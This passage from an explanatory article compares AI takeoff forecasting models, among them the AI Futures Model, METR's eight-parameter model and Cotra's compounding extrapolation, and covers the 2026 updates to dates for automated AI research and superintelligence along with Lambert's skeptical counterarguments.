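The third stage is the feedback that follows. Further gains in coding add little by then, so the outcome depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, so with taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last, and the doublings would get shorter in only 38 percent of simulations. If the first doubling takes six months, four doublings take about 32 months at the new median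 and 15 months at the AI 2027 rate. The simulated companies also keep adding compute, so progress is faster than it would be from taste alone.

The two lead forecasters' medians for the time from automated coding to superintelligence were about 2 years and 1.5 years, both shorter than the simulation's median. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the simulation gave a 26 percent chance of less than one year and a 43 percent chance of less than three, so its median was above three years. Lifland raised these chances to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because companies could switch to research that needs less compute. The short forecasts therefore depend heavily on judgement about factors outside the model.

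The forecast date for an automated coder depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential trend moved his date from 2029 to 2034, and Kwa found that changing one parameter for the trend's shape could move it from 2028 to 2049. After the automated coder arrives, the most important assumption is how much research taste AI gains with each increase in effective compute. It is also very uncertain how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 200 times.

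### Why it expected a slower start than AI 2027

With median parameters, the older method gave January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. The new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the roughly five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
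| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counted as an input | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

The largest change corrected two problems. In the older method, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast for ever. The older method also overestimated the speed-up from partly capable AI. It assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would provide the square root of the final speed-up, or threefold if the final speed-up were ninefold. About half of the resulting overestimate came from a bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

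These corrections were sound, but they may have made this part of the forecast less accurate. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that METR's estimate for Anthropic implied a speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. If METR is right, the older method's higher estimates of early speed-ups were closer to the truth, even though the reasoning behind them was flawed.

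### What moved the dates in 2026

The first update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had followed the faster trend in time horizons, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

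Kokotajlo also shortened the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80 percent of the time, from ones that take a person three years to ones that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This three-fold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. A good part of his shift therefore came from changing how he interpreted the measurements.

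By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain over working without AI (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

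All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the parameters for each method and admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit their existing views. The doubling time for uplift also rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these answers imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo discounted them because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model and other researchers he respects expected slower growth.

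The August version was also the first to simulate the leading company's training run. In earlier versions, every software improvement took effect as soon as AI found it. Including the training run made the period after automated coding somewhat longer and very fast outcomes less likely. Halstead expected that the model still left out other sequential steps, so he set a minimum of six months for that period in a quarter of his simulations.

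*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, made the largest change. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI alone was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November had been under 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. Kokotajlo had then thought there was about a 50 percent chance of full automation before 2029. Now all of the forecasters thought it would probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

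They checked this against several simpler methods and against their own model, keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7.

| Method | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, simulations matching 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
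| Anthropic's levels of task automation keep rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff's reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect. But they are far from independent, since most rely on data about one company, and some of that data is its employees' impressions. The earliest date is the least trustworthy because it comes from simulations that were rare even under the most aggressive assumptions. In the typical one, AI had a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When a model gives an outcome such a low probability, the model may be wrong in a way that filtering its simulations can't fix. Requiring the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May also produced later dates.

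Mowshowitz thinks full automation in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the update but thinks forecasters should have made a large part of it months earlier, when the companies were describing their pace. He also worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline.

### METR's simpler model

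The December version of the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters. METR's Thomas Kwa wanted to know how many of them the conclusions needed, and in February 2026 he built a version with eight, which is the source of the earlier figures for labour uplift at each level of automation. Its central equation is

growth rate of software = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of work AI has automated, C is compute and S is software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set the weights of labour and compute, and β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Better software raises f, which in turn speeds up research. Research taste isn't a separate skill in the model, so the model can estimate when automation will happen but isn't meant to describe what superhuman taste would do afterwards.

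In the median simulation, AI passes 99 percent automation of AI research in late 2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times as high as it would be without growth in automation, compute and staff. β and the extra effective compute needed to automate more of the work matter most. The date of 99 percent automation moves past 2036 only if both are unfavourable. The weight of labour hardly changes the date, because compute and automated labour both grow quickly.

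Kwa deliberately chose three cautious assumptions. The first is that AI's abilities don't grow faster than exponentially unless the inputs to research do. He started software progress at fivefold a year, which now looks slow because it is half of Ho's best guess. The second, that automation never quite reaches 100 percent, remains untested and matters mainly as automation nears completion. The third is that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work, although the additional experiments Anthropic's researchers now run suggest it sometimes can.

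METR's later measurement tests the three together. With Kwa's parameters in the middle of their ranges, the model predicts that AI would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast by October 2026. The most favourable starting share, speed of automation and weight of labour raise this to about 1.5, still below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derived. The model's prediction for 2026 was therefore too low, unless the true speed-up lies near the bottom of METR's range.

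Some of Kwa's simplifications make his model predict faster progress. He assumed that adding only compute or only labour could speed up research without limit, whereas the AI Futures Model treats the two as slight complements. He also left out training time, so better software immediately automates more work in his model.

### If the acceleration compounds

The day after METR published its report, Cotra argued that it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

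She starts from her estimate of a ten-fold labour uplift, and doubts Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. Better models should raise the uplift further, which would produce still better models sooner.

A simple example shows how this could fit into a year. Suppose AI progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the speed doubles again each time the field makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The first year's worth of progress takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. The total approaches 12 months but never exceeds it, however many doublings there are. If each doubling took two years' worth of progress instead, the limit would be 24 months.

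Cotra's own reasoning gives the main argument against the extrapolation. As the easy improvements run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. The extrapolation is also sensitive to how recently the speed-up began. Suppose AI's contribution was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, as in one of Lifland and colleagues' tests, and the amount above 1 keeps growing by the same factor every six months. Progress would then be almost ten times as fast as the old pace by November 2027. If the May figure was really 1.4, progress would be only about three times as fast. Anthropic's public data can't distinguish between these two histories, and in either case a three-month training run would make the later steps take longer.

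### What each model leaves out

| Model | Partial automation | Division of labour | Compute | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Share of tasks rises with effective compute | Tasks differ only in how capable AI must be | Grows with investment | Left out |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Speed-up rises between milestones | Coding first, then the rest of research | Held fixed | No separate term |
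| Davidson and Houlden | One jump, or a five-year ramp | Left out | Held fixed | Added in a second version, where runs shorten |
| AI Futures Model | Share of coding tasks rises along an S-curve | Coding and research taste separate | Grows, and limits experiments | Left out until August 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | S-curve that never reaches 100 percent | People do whatever AI can't; taste not separate | Grows, with more weight than labour | Left out |
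| Cotra's extrapolation | Inferred from the measured speed-up | Left out | Same weight as labour | Left out |

None of these models includes the months people need to learn new work, or a company's choice to keep people checking results. Bodkin's version of the AI Futures Model, which separates judgement about real value from the rest of research taste, shows that such details can move a forecast date by more than a year. The forecasts also describe the fastest technically feasible path, so waiting periods like the one Anthropic has announced would add weeks or months.

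Some of the disagreement is about evidence. When the AI Futures Project revisited Davidson's 2023 model, newer data on compute and algorithms moved the median from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s without any change to the model's structure. METR's report had a similar effect on the group's own model. If further measurements showed that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by only 1.2 or 1.3 times, much of November's update would have to be reversed.

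A model's structure affects its forecast of what happens after automation more than its forecast of when automation happens. Early in 2026, Lifland expected automated coding in early 2032 and Kwa expected nearly complete automation of research later that year, although one model had four times as many parameters as the other. The models' forecasts for the following years differ because only the AI Futures Model includes research taste as a separate skill that can keep improving far beyond the human level. Today's data can't show whether research taste would improve that much. The data also can't show whether the last few percent of research tasks will be especially hard to automate, because no company is close enough to automating them.

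### Will the ramp-up flatten?

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is transforming research but doesn't expect a runaway acceleration. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he predicted at least a year of rapid progress, helped by coding assistants that make it easier to train larger models. By October he agreed that models would be superhuman at engineering large computer clusters within a few years. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he argues that this will make experiments far easier without making the resulting models dramatically different in nature. He thinks researchers who expect AI to outperform them soon are generalising from its rapid gains in engineering.

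In terms of the AI Futures Model, Lambert expects the first stage to succeed but doubts that the later ones will follow. Good ideas would become more valuable than good execution, and the pace of progress would depend on how quickly people and AI find those ideas.

In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), a response to AI 2027, Lambert called a rise from 2 to 100 times the normal pace within a few years very unlikely. AlphaGo, the system that mastered the game of Go, far surpassed people because it only had to deal with the game, and every game had a clear winner. Few parts of AI research have such clear tests, and those that do, such as processing more training text, aren't what limits progress. Lambert also expected each new ability to cost more than the last, and pointed out that developers train towards popular benchmarks, so steep gains on them exaggerate general improvement.

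Lambert's essay said that abilities in the areas researchers measure were continuing to improve but not accelerating, whereas Epoch AI and METR have since found faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the past 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had also underestimated progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That record is a reason to discount confident claims of an imminent slowdown, but it concerns the growth of AI's abilities. Forecasts of a runaway feedback loop haven't yet been tested in the same way.

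Lambert's point about clear tests has held up better. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and models still do poorly when they have to invent a method or judge open-ended work. But TasteVal shows that they can choose experiments well when the goal is fixed, a skill that goes beyond engineering. Lambert gives no figure for where the pace would level off, so a twofold or even threefold speed-up is compatible with his view.

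In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Lambert adds that the competitive culture of the leading companies amplifies alarm about the pace of progress, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. This is a good reason to discount staff polls, but a weaker reason to discount benchmark data. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio worries about the timing of METR's report, which appeared with its most useful parts redacted shortly before Anthropic was due to list its shares. A company selling shares benefits from a reputation for rapid progress, although METR reached its own conclusion.

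The two sides' predictions should begin to differ visibly during 2027. If Lambert is right, the speed-up should grow more slowly as AI takes over the last of the engineering, because ideas and experiments will then limit the pace of research. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research taste to be improving quickly enough by then for the speed-up to keep growing.
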